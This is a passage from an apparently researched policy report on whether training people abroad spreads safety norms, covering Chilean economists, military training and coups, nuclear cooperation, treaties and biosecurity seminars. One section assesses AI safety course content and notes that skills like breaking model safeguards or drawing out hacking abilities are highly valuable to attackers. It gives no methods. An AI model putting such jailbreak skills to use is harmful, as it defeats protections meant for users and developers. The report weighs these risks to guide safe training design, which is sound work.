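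A small group trained abroad can have a large influence on policy at home, as happened in Chile. In the 1950s and 1960s, dozens of Chilean economists studied at the University of Chicago, and after the 1973 coup several of them ran economic policy for General Pinochet. Under his dictatorship, they thoroughly applied the professional doctrine they had learned in a democracy. So people can bring home the norms of their profession without the political values of the country that taught them, which is probably good news for anyone hoping to spread safety practices to countries with very different governments.

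But the economists did not have to be right to succeed. Financial crises in the 1990s and 2000s led many in the profession to reconsider their views, and in 2012 the IMF accepted that capital controls can sometimes be useful. A safety practice spread by a well-placed team of graduates could also turn out to be mistaken, and the team may be slow to give it up.

### How discrimination changed students' views

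Students do not always come to like the values of the country where they study. In *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (2020), Fan, Pan and colleagues describe an experiment they ran on Chinese first-year undergraduates in the United States. They ran it in late spring 2020, when hostility toward Chinese people had risen with the Covid pandemic. The experiment included 312 students at 62 institutions, according to NextShark's *Racism Makes Chinese Students in the US More Supportive of China*.

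Students who read xenophobic comments about China as part of the survey then expressed more support for authoritarian rule in China than those who had not read them. Anger at the comments seems to have been the main cause, since the researchers write in Good Authority that the students' opinion of the American political system did not fall. The change was concentrated among the students who would otherwise have been most open to democratic values, so discrimination did the most harm to the people whom the organizers of an exchange program would most hope to reach.

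Because the researchers controlled who read the comments, selection cannot explain the difference between the groups. The experiment therefore provides some of the strongest causal evidence in the field, though on a narrow point. The students answered soon after reading the comments, and some of their anger may have faded within days. The experiment also does not compare students in America with similar people who stayed in China, so it shows that bad treatment can undo some of the effect of foreign study, but not how large that effect was.

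The same could happen in technical training. A visa officer who treats a visiting engineer as a likely spy, or a host who keeps foreign fellows out of certain meetings, may have good security reasons, but the visitor may still go home angry, with all the technical knowledge and less respect for the people who taught it. The letter that General Qian wanted from Washington suggests that the Cox Report still rankled five years later.

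### Foreign officers and American military training

The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign military officers, partly to teach them respect for human rights and obedience to civilian governments. Its main program, International Military Education and Training (IMET), teaches both. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, tested whether this made military coups less likely, using data from 189 countries between 1970 and 2009. They found the opposite, with military-backed coup attempts in 5.3 percent of years for countries that had received some IMET training, compared with 2.7 percent for countries that had received none.

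These raw figures could mislead, since poor and unstable countries tend both to receive aid and to have coups. Savage and Caverley therefore controlled for income, civil war, military spending, other aid and the time since the last coup, and also compared trained countries with similar untrained ones. The risk of a coup still roughly doubled between low and high levels of training. The absolute increase is small. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage writes that the risk rises from about 1 percent a year to 2 percent for an average country.

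The Americans probably did not simply choose countries where a coup was coming. American law requires the government to cut off IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government, so countries with recent coups tended to get less training, which should have hidden any link between training and coups. But countries may differ in other ways that the data do not capture. Savage and Caverley also looked mainly at IMET and one counterterrorism program, while the United States runs more than 30 training programs for foreign forces. Other researchers who examined a wider range of these programs found no overall relationship with coups.

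Savage and Caverley argue that training gives officers skills, contacts and prestige that are useful to anyone who wants to seize power. Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in 2012, had taken courses in four American states and proudly wore a US Marine Corps pin. Two other findings fit this explanation. Other American military aid, such as equipment, was not associated with more coups, and training was not associated with more coups by civilians. If training had merely made officers more sympathetic to popular revolts, civilians might have overthrown governments more often.

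Course content also seems to have made a difference. At the School of the Americas, a US Army school for Latin American soldiers, many officers learned counterinsurgency (fighting rebels in their own country), while others learned conventional warfare against foreign armies. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, analyzed 22,000 course attendances there. Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while conventional warfare courses helped keep civilians in control. An average across all courses would have hidden these opposite effects.

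Trainees may also learn things that nobody set out to teach. In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin found that commanders trained at the same school weakened democratic institutions where they were in charge and carried out more operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, but did no better against armed groups. The school's declassified manuals contained no instructions to target civilians, but they blurred the difference between fighting rebels and controlling the population. The study relies on near-random variation in where commanders were posted, which addresses the concern that armies sent trained officers to the most violent places. It may deal less well with how armies chose officers for the school.

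The point in this research most relevant to safety training is that students gain status and skill along with values, and can later use the status and skill without the values. Some scientists who studied abroad went home to build weapons programs. In a laboratory the risk is usually more ordinary. For example, a graduate may use a foreign certificate to win promotion and then never mention safety again.

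### What soldiers say they believe

Surveys of trained officers are much more encouraging than the data on coups. A researcher surveyed 350 members of the Hungarian military, 140 of whom had completed American training, and concluded that trainees learn democratic values, according to The World's *US-educated foreign soldiers learn democratic values, study shows* (2021). But Hungary had already been a democracy for decades, and its army chose which officers to send for its own reasons, so those who went may have held these values before they left.

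An experiment in Liberia helps explain how the surveys and the coup data could both be right. The United States rebuilt the Liberian army after the civil war ended in 2003. Soldiers with more American training expressed much stronger support for both human rights and civilian control. In *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022), Joyce then gave soldiers a case where the two values conflict because civilian leaders order the army to repress protests. Soldiers tended to put loyalty to their unit and the military first, and those with the most American training did so most strongly.

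The Liberian training would have looked successful in a survey limited to general principles. Real decisions about safety are usually more like Joyce's case. Almost every engineer agrees that people should report accidents and that a team should meet its deadlines. If a course teaches both principles but not which comes first, graduates fall back on loyalty to their colleagues.

### Emigrants who keep their ties

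Many students never go home, and other people leave to work rather than study. Both groups can still influence the country they left through phone calls, visits, money and joint research. *Emigration and democracy* (Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues, 2011) examined a large sample of developing countries over time and found that emigration increases democracy and economic freedom at home. Education at home also increases both, so the overall effect of skilled people leaving is ambiguous, because they may send back useful ideas but their country loses educated citizens. In the study, there is no such loss when unskilled people leave, so the overall effect is positive.

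Moldova offers a better way to separate the effect of emigration from the reasons people leave. Few Moldovans worked abroad until the late 1990s, when an economic crisis pushed many to leave, some for Western Europe and others for Russia. In a study published in 2017, the economist Toman Barsbai and three colleagues compared communities by how many people had left and where they had gone. Communities with more emigrants in Western Europe turned away from the Communist Party in the elections of the following decade, and the party lost power in 2009. Emigration to Russia did not have this effect.

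Comparing destinations helps separate the influence of ideas from the other effects of emigration. Families receive money from abroad and villages lose workers whether emigrants go to Italy or Russia. If only westward emigration changed votes, what the emigrants saw and described is a more plausible cause than their absence. But villages with ties to Italy may have differed from those with ties to Russia in ways that were already changing their politics. The researchers could account for how communities had voted before the wave of emigration, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

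In a 2008 study of how technical knowledge spreads, the economist William Kerr used inventors' names on patents to estimate how many people of Chinese, Indian and other origins were doing research in each field in the United States. Researchers abroad cited US-based inventors of their own ethnicity 30 to 50 percent more often than they cited others. When the links between a country's emigrant scientists and an American field became 10 percent stronger, output in that country's matching industry rose by about 1 to 3 percent.

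Economic growth might itself lead countries to send more scientists abroad, so Kerr also used changes in American immigration quotas. The quota changes affected how many scientists could come but had nothing to do with any one industry in their home countries. The effects were strongest in high technology and among Chinese economies.

Kerr's study shows that emigrants can pass on know-how at a distance, some of it probably tacit. Firms have every reason to ask their contacts abroad about better ways to make computer chips, because that knowledge can help them sell more chips. But a better way to test for hazards may only delay a product's release. Safety knowledge would therefore probably travel more slowly through the same contacts, unless a regulator or customer at home had begun to ask for it.

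### African scientists who went home

For many years, the US National Institutes of Health paid for African scientists to learn HIV research at American universities, and many of them returned home. Caroline Fry, who studies the economics of science, reported in 2023 that after a trained scientist returned, colleagues who had never left published more, mainly on HIV, than similar scientists who gained no such colleague. Much of the benefit seems to have come because returnees introduced people at home to their contacts in the United States.

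This study is unusually relevant to safety training because it measures effects on other people in the institution, which programs for training trainers are meant to produce. It also relies on publications rather than on returnees' accounts of themselves, and it controls for lasting differences in talent by comparing the same colleagues before and after a returnee arrived. The main remaining doubt is that returnees may prefer institutions that are already improving, where colleagues would have published more anyway. Scientists are also rewarded for publishing, so colleagues had more reason to use a returnee's contacts to write papers than they would have had to copy the returnee's habit of recording every spill.

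### Returnees and emigrants compared

A returnee who runs a laboratory can do things that an emigrant cannot, such as rewrite its procedures, refuse to let an untrained student use a machine, and pay for new equipment. The Chinese specialists who founded their country's system of nuclear safeguards, and the seven who came back to teach in the Wuhan laboratory, had to be in China to do that work.

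But a returnee's knowledge goes out of date, and the friendships that keep it current fade. Colleagues at home may not want to hear how things are done elsewhere, and Dreher and Yu's study of leaders shows that returnees may have to play down what they learned. Emigrants, by contrast, keep working with the latest methods and can answer a question the same day. They can also say things that would be risky at home, though their former colleagues may not be free to act on them.

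Whether returnees or emigrants who stay abroad matter more depends partly on how many people go back. Spilimbergo cites an estimate that 51 percent of foreigners who completed graduate degrees in the United States in 1994 and 1995 were still paying American taxes in 1999. In computer science and engineering, the figure was 63 percent. If 100 engineers train abroad and 63 stay, the 37 returnees would have to be about 1.7 times as influential, on average, as the emigrants to have the same total effect at home. A funder who counts only returnees could therefore miss a large part of what a program achieves. This risk is greatest for China and India, the two largest countries, because their students had the highest stay rates.

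The comparison leaves out what the home institution loses. If a laboratory's only safety officer leaves for a fellowship and then takes a job in California, the advice they send home by email may not make up for their absence. A large institution can replace such a person fairly easily, but in a small one the whole practice may collapse. Docquier and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in skilled emigration generally.

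The scientists Fry studied returned home and stayed useful because they kept their American contacts, which suggests that a funder doesn't have to choose between return and ties abroad. The physicist Yang Fujia's friendship with Ray Nix was useful to both countries' laboratories for the same reason. A funder could pay for a returnee to visit the host laboratory every year, or for a former host to spend a month at the returnee's laboratory. Either would cost far less than another fellowship and would address the main weakness of going home, which is losing touch with colleagues abroad. Emigrants could similarly teach for a few weeks at their old universities.

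### When norms came back

The evidence is strongest that what people bring home depends on where they went. The students in Spilimbergo's study and the migrants from Moldova both brought back what their hosts practiced. This suggests that a program that teaches careful testing will probably have less influence if nobody at the host institution tests carefully.

Having colleagues at home who share the training probably matters nearly as much. Chwieroth's economists changed policy as teams, whereas the Liberian soldiers reverted to the loyalties of the group around them. A funder with money for ten places might achieve more by training four people from one laboratory than one each from ten, though it would reach fewer laboratories. Neither study compared the two approaches directly, so this is a reasonable guess that someone could test. Graduates also need the authority to act on what they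 know. The research on national leaders and finance officials covers only people who had that authority, so it offers little evidence about junior engineers whose managers aren't interested.

Most of these studies would have been better with a comparison planned in advance. Jones surveyed 571 American students over the winter break, comparing those who had just returned from a fall semester abroad with those who would go in the spring. Since both groups had chosen to go, this largely removes the usual selection effect. A safety fellowship with two intakes a year could do the same with little extra effort, by asking incoming fellows how they work and comparing their answers with those of the group that has just finished.

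Such a survey would still measure what people say rather than what they do, and political attitudes are only a rough guide to safety practice. Safety norms should be easier to bring home than democracy, because a single director can introduce a safety procedure, while democracy requires a ruler to risk losing power and millions of people to change how they behave. But safety also takes staff time and equipment, which holding a political opinion in a private survey does not. Many of the African biosafety trainees were motivated but lacked those resources.

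The studies of economists and scientists are therefore a better guide than the studies of democracy, because they looked at what professionals did in their jobs. But the economists had the power to change the rules and the scientists had an incentive to publish, advantages that safety trainers often lack. A returning engineer who has neither may not change much in the laboratory, even after a sincere change of attitude.

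## When training spreads dangerous skills as well as safety

Trainees who lack the power to change safety practice at home still return with new skills, some of which may be dangerous. For example, teaching someone to work with the Ebola virus without catching it also gives them the ability to work with the virus. Better teaching does not remove this problem, because long, hands-on work beside an expert, which seems to be the best way to pass on safe habits, also passes on the most tacit knowledge about the hazard itself.

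Civil nuclear cooperation provides the longest record of whether training spreads dangerous skills. Since the 1950s, governments have trained foreign scientists and supplied reactors for peaceful use, and political scientists have tried to determine whether this help led to nuclear weapons.

### The Atoms for Peace bargain

After the Second World War, the United States kept its nuclear technology to itself. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, calls this strategy "develop and deny" and says it lasted from a 1946 law until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In December 1953, President Eisenhower had proposed sharing the technology for peaceful purposes, an idea known as Atoms for Peace. Governments wrote it into the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and later into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.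 The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the treaty as offering countries benefits in return for agreeing not to develop or possess nuclear weapons.

Suppliers of civil nuclear technology attached few conditions in the early years. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) defends the policy overall but acknowledges that they even exported large amounts of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors. The strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter warned in the 1960s that civilian and military nuclear technology hardly differed. Many more people agreed with them after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. Some critics now object to ordinary student exchanges and scientific conferences as well.

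### Whether the help led to weapons

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help under these agreements were more likely to start a nuclear weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for help that many people consider harmless, such as training nuclear scientists. Fuhrmann expanded the argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

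Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical aid, the most widely available kind. Much of this aid supports medicine and farming, but the aid they linked to weapons programs since 1972 concerned the fuel cycle, the steps from mining and enriching uranium to dealing with used fuel. These are the skills closest to making a bomb, so the result is consistent with the idea that what people learn affects what their governments do later. But a government that secretly wanted a bomb would also ask for this kind of aid.

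That second possibility is reverse causation, which can produce a strong correlation between foreign help and weapons programs even when the help has no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries secretly want nuclear weapons. All 20 sign cooperation agreements, and so do 40 of the other 80. Ten of the 20 then start weapons programs, which they would have done without any help. A researcher would find programs in 10 of the 60 countries with agreements and in none of the 40 without, and might conclude that cooperation caused the programs. Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries does not rule out reverse causation, because those countries have the most reason both to use foreign help for weapons and to seek it for that purpose.

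The order of events gives some support to the idea of reverse causation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Only five had started a nuclear energy program first. Five more began building power reactors after starting weapons work, and seven had no energy program while they pursued weapons. Another 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. Miller finds that countries with energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

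However, Miller studied power reactors, and a country can train hundreds of scientists without building one. China and Israel are among the seven countries without an energy program, yet China had Soviet help in the 1950s and Israel built its reactor with French help. So Miller's result is weak evidence on whether training is safe.

Other researchers disagree about which kinds of help matter. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. In a book published the same year, Matthew Kroenig argued that only sensitive help, such as technology for extracting plutonium from used fuel, promotes the spread of weapons. Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and in some of them countries that received civilian help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe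 that help could have this effect and suspected that the models had left something out. Models that link help to a greater likelihood of acquiring weapons may also have left something out.

The evidence against fuel-cycle help is therefore fairly strong, since the statistics and the technology support the same conclusion. The evidence against general scientific training is much weaker. Agreements often combine training with equipment and fuel, which makes it hard to tell how much the training contributed. Weapons programs are also rare, so any risk that training adds in a typical country must be small, though a single program can do enormous harm.

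### Qian Xuesen and A. Q. Khan

Qian Xuesen left China in 1935 to study in the United States, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on rockets for the American military during the Second World War. In 1950, American officials accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the United States for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led missile development.

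American training clearly helped China in this case. But Qian had spent much of his career working for the United States and might have stayed if officials had treated him differently. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time, later called their treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In 1972 he took a job with a Dutch company that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen designs and the names of suppliers, ran the country's enrichment program and later sold the technology abroad. Acton reports that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea use centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco.

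Many engineers had degrees like Khan's, but few had access to Urenco's designs. A university that turned Khan away might have prevented the theft by luck, whereas better security at the company would have addressed the problem directly. For fellowship planners, this suggests reviewing what fellows can open on the host's computers as carefully as what they will study.

Both men are famous because of what they did afterward, so their cases cannot show how often scientists who train abroad go on to work on weapons. Thousands of others trained abroad and never did.

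### What refusing to train people would achieve

Many trainees would have learned the same things elsewhere. The physicist Scott Kemp, whose work Miller cites, has shown that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges on its own, and most countries that did so escaped detection. A country refused by one supplier can also turn to another, as China's weapons scientists did when they worked with Russian institutes. Still, if refusing to train a country's engineers delays a dangerous program by five years, diplomats have five more years to stop it.

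Refusing to cooperate also reduces a supplier's influence. Only 12 countries make fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, while 31 run nuclear energy programs, so most operators depend on foreign suppliers. In 1978, the United States began to require countries that wanted its nuclear exports to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. Cooperation also lets outsiders see more of a country's nuclear work. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, partly because its analysts expected Iraq to seek a weapon through an energy program. Iraq took a more secretive route and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

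Training someone gives a host much less lasting influence than supplying a reactor gives the supplier. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and the supplier can refuse to send it, but nobody can take back what a trainee has learned. The host keeps some influence only if the trainee continues to need something from it, such as access to equipment, an annual certificate or an invitation to return.

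Foreign ties can also make a dangerous program harder to staff. Hymans studied Yugoslavia, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls were minimal. Its scientists could find jobs abroad, so they felt freer to complain or leave, and this hastened the nuclear program's collapse. The case is useful because Yugoslavia should have done well if help was all it needed. But Miller counts Yugoslavia among the countries that only explored nuclear weapons, so its experience may not apply to governments that are fully committed to building them.

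Some safety skills are of little use for making anything dangerous. IAEA inspectors check uranium much as an auditor checks money, by comparing what went into a plant with what came out. A plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium receives about 7 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. If its product contains 5 kilograms of that isotope and its waste contains 1.5, half a kilogram is missing, and the inspectors will want to know whether someone took it or the instruments were slightly inaccurate. A person can become very good at this without learning how to enrich uranium. The Chinese specialists who founded their country's nuclear safeguards system had learned this kind of work in American laboratories, but the US government withheld methods of warhead safety.

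Suppliers can sometimes let others use a technology without revealing how it works. Urenco provides centrifuges to plants in the United States and France under what Acton calls a "black box" arrangement, which keeps the operators from learning secret details of the design.

### Sorting the content of AI safety courses

AI safety courses also teach a range of things, from bookkeeping to skills that developers and attackers would both want. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them.

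| Course content | What a graduate can newly do | Value for building stronger models | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Record failures and share them | Very low | Low, if reports leave out working attacks |
| Risk management | Set warning levels and decide who can stop a release | Very low | Very low |
| Running a ready-made evaluation | Score a model on an existing test | Low to moderate, since scores reveal weaknesses to fix | Low |
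| Drawing out hidden abilities | Get a model's best performance at, say, hacking | Moderate | High |
| Breaking safeguards | Make a model answer requests it should refuse | Low | High, until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Training models to follow instructions | Make a model do what people ask | High | Moderate |

The last row is awkward because much alignment research belongs there. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety method. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method had also made the model more useful, and the same kind of training helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

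Alignment training can help engineers in poorer countries build more useful models. These models aren't weapons, and a funder may be glad to see them built. But a developer could adopt the techniques that improve its product and ignore the safety testing. This is especially likely with alignment because those techniques bring in revenue, while a test that might delay a release costs money.

How much a course adds also depends on who attends. Engineers at a leading Chinese developer already know how to train a model on human preferences and would learn little from a lecture on it. But they might learn a great deal from a month beside someone unusually skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities, because much of that skill is tacit. The same month would matter less for a civil servant who will never test a model this way.

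The content that is safest to teach is often the easiest to write down. A good template for incident reports may therefore achieve as much as flying twenty people to London to hear about one. Personal contact is more likely to be worth funding when the difficulty is social. For example, an engineer may know how to fill in the form but doubt that colleagues report their own mistakes. A few weeks in a team that does so could remove that doubt.

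### When safety encourages bolder use

Even a course that teaches nothing dangerous can increase risk if it makes people bolder. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. But in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless.

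Laboratories and AI companies may respond more strongly than drivers, because they often adopt safety measures to do something riskier. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on precautions so they could resume experiments they had paused. Staff train for a maximum-containment laboratory because they intend to handle microbes they would otherwise avoid. An AI developer that learns to test for dangerous capabilities may feel ready to release a model it would have held back, or to publish its weights.

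Total risk depends on how often people do dangerous work as well as how safely they do it. If training halves the chance of an accident in each experiment, a laboratory that doubles its experiments should expect as many accidents as before, and one that triples them should expect 50 percent more. Training that removed 90 percent of the risk would allow ten times as many experiments with the same expected number of accidents. If the new experiments are also more dangerous than the old ones, a smaller increase cancels the benefit.

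More activity is not necessarily a failure. The experiments that resumed after Asilomar led to many medicines, including human insulin made in bacteria. The worst case is training that increases confidence more than safety. A developer that has learned to run one set of tests may treat a pass as proof that a model is safe, even though a more skilled tester would have found the problem. Short courses probably carry more of this risk than long ones, because a certificate from a five-day course can look much like one from a year-long course.

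### A test for a syllabus

A funder can check a proposed course one unit at a time, with four questions:

1. What will graduates be able to do that they could not do before, and who other than a safety team would pay for that skill?
2. How long would the same people need to learn it from public papers and software?
3. Could the unit serve its safety purpose without the dangerous part, for example by using a sealed tool, an old model or an invented incident?
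4. What might the graduates' employers do sooner, or more often, because they feel safer?

If nobody outside a safety team wants the skill, the second and third questions hardly matter. If others do want it and it is hard to learn elsewhere, the organizers should remove the dangerous part or restrict the unit to people who already have comparable skills. The fourth question applies to every unit, even harmless ones. A funder could ask employers to state before the course which test results would stop a release, which would make it harder for them to treat attendance as permission to release.

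Someone other than the organizers should answer these questions. In 2009, GE Hitachi applied for a license to build an American plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. According to Acton, the government never assessed whether the plant would help the technology spread to other countries. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from GE Hitachi. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

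Suppose an organizer proposes a course for engineers at a foreign AI developer, with units on reporting incidents, drawing out a model's hacking skills, and training models on human preferences. The reporting unit is easy to approve. The hacking unit is a harder decision, because giving the engineers a sealed tool instead would keep them from learning when to stop trying, which is most of what they need to know. The unit may still be worth teaching if the developer's models are already good enough at hacking to need the test and the funder trusts the developer with the skill. The organizer can drop the unit on human preferences, since the developer's product team has a strong incentive to pay for that training itself.

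## What treaties do with and without trained people

A funder can choose what a course teaches but cannot require the graduates' employers to use it. Treaties place obligations on governments, which can pass them on to laboratories and companies through national law. If this happened reliably, training people a few dozen at a time would be a slow way to spread a safety norm.

### What a treaty can add

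Personal contact spreads a norm unevenly, which isn't good enough for some hazards. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about companies that produce DNA to order. Some check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus, but a customer they turn away can try a company in a country that doesn't require the check. If meetings and courses persuaded 90 of 100 companies to check their orders, a determined buyer could still try the other ten. A treaty covering every country could close that gap if governments enforced it.

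Treaties can also protect a government that wants to act. After Uruguay restricted cigarette packaging, the tobacco company Philip Morris took it to arbitration and lost in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as of paramount importance to Uruguay's defense. A well-trained health official could have designed the same packaging rule, but the official's training would not have persuaded the tribunal. The treaty also has a governing body and a permanent secretariat, so the work can outlast the people who began it. The paper acknowledges that treaty negotiations can fail or produce something unworkable, and that the costs come years before any benefit.

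### What 224 studies found

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out whether treaties work. Hoffman says in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the review took ten years and that the team went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically. They combined the results of the 82 better ones. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

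Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labor afterward, perhaps because repressive governments signed for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with less child labor.

Governments have more reason to enforce trade treaties than other kinds of treaty. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a reason to bring a case when another breaks its commitments. By contrast, a government that mistreats its own citizens usually does its treaty partners no harm. Hoffman's team found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that might make the other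 kinds of treaty more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. However, governments may accept penalties most readily where they already expect to comply, so adding penalties to a weak treaty might achieve less than this finding suggests.

The average also depends on how the team compared such different outcomes. They converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. For example, if a treaty cuts violations by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 1 point, z is 4, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the standard error is 4 points, z is only 1, even though the estimated effect is the same. Economists have enormous amounts of trade data, while weapons researchers have only a few dozen relevant countries to study, so some of the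 gap between trade treaties and the rest may reflect better data. Researchers have also studied only a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from the date governments signed a treaty than from ratification or the date it became law. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may socialize governments, and that this may matter more than the legal process that follows. If so, part of what looks like the effect of law comes from contact among negotiators, much as Johnston argued about Chinese diplomats. But governments also tend to sign when they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody at the talks persuaded anybody.

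### Whether the nuclear treaty prevented weapons programs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a security treaty, so the review's average would lead one to expect little from it. But it comes with inspections, and countries that break it risk sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, who had earlier linked civilian nuclear help to weapons programs, tested the treaty's effect with Yonatan Lupu in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*

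Countries choose whether to join a treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure and then found them too hard to build. In the third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it but could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty made a difference only in the second and third groups, but countries in all three have good reason to say they never wanted nuclear weapons.

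To account for differences between countries that join the treaty and those that don't, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify it in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 percent chance for members. By their count, six of 13 earlier studies had found less proliferation among members, and the other seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

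Their method can match countries only on what researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the evidence, so two countries that look alike in the data may have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The CSIS article calls their answer the most credible statistical one so far, but says that probably no one can ever settle the question, because no one can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

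Political scientists had already argued over the same problem in finance, where the evidence for treaties is strongest. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule complied because of their promise or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), pointed out that a treaty may attract countries that are already inclined to comply and also hold them to their promise when that inclination fades.

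Membership also coincides with other influences. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non proliferation treaty*, Robert Einhorn, who authorized the 1994 contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, credits the treaty together with the norm it created, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. American promises to defend allies have probably mattered as well. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, warns that allies who doubt those promises are now discussing nuclear options. A government's trust in its ally is harder to record in a dataset than the existence of a formal alliance.

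The treaty's broad record is still impressive. More than 20 countries have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, according to SWP, and of these only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, this time over Iran, yet delegates defended the treaty in their closing statements rather than threatening to leave. The treaty therefore seems to restrain countries even when their diplomats fail to agree.

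A treaty also needs trained people with the right powers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. Iraq was doing secret weapons work in other buildings at the same site, but under the rules inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared. Better training would have helped them very little. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that choose to accept it.

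### A treaty few biologists had thought about

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Each member must take the measures needed to prevent violations on its territory, but can choose those measures itself. From 1986 onward, the convention's review conferences recommended teaching it to scientists and doctors, as the National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) recounts. But hardly anyone had the job of bringing the treaty's legal obligation or these recommendations into laboratories.

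In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, a biologist who had moved into arms control, interviewed some British life scientists and found little awareness that others could misuse their research. They suspected that many scientists would not understand a questionnaire on the subject, so from October 2004 they led discussions in university departments' regular seminars. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert 2005) describes the first 25, nearly all of them in Britain. Each began with an Australian experiment in which researchers added a gene to the mousepox virus and unexpectedly made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. Participants were asked whether the journal should have published the result, and whether anyone should have done the experiment if they had foreseen the danger.

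Many participants thought the questions missed the point, because somebody would eventually do the work and every expert would then know about it. Some also said that publication posed little danger, because other scientists would struggle to repeat an experiment from a short paper. These views are hard to reconcile, and the organizers learned to use one to challenge the other. They had planned to use the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus as an extreme case, to see where scientists would draw a line, but they dropped the slide because participants who thought scientific advances were inevitable didn't see any reason to draw one.

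The seminars eventually reached more than 2,500 people in 13 countries. Dando's *Biographical Sketch* reports that practicing life scientists, with few exceptions, had hardly thought about how others might misuse their work. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, adds that scientists in Britain, other European countries, South Africa and the United States were generally unaware of what the convention prohibits, although it had by then been in force for some thirty years.

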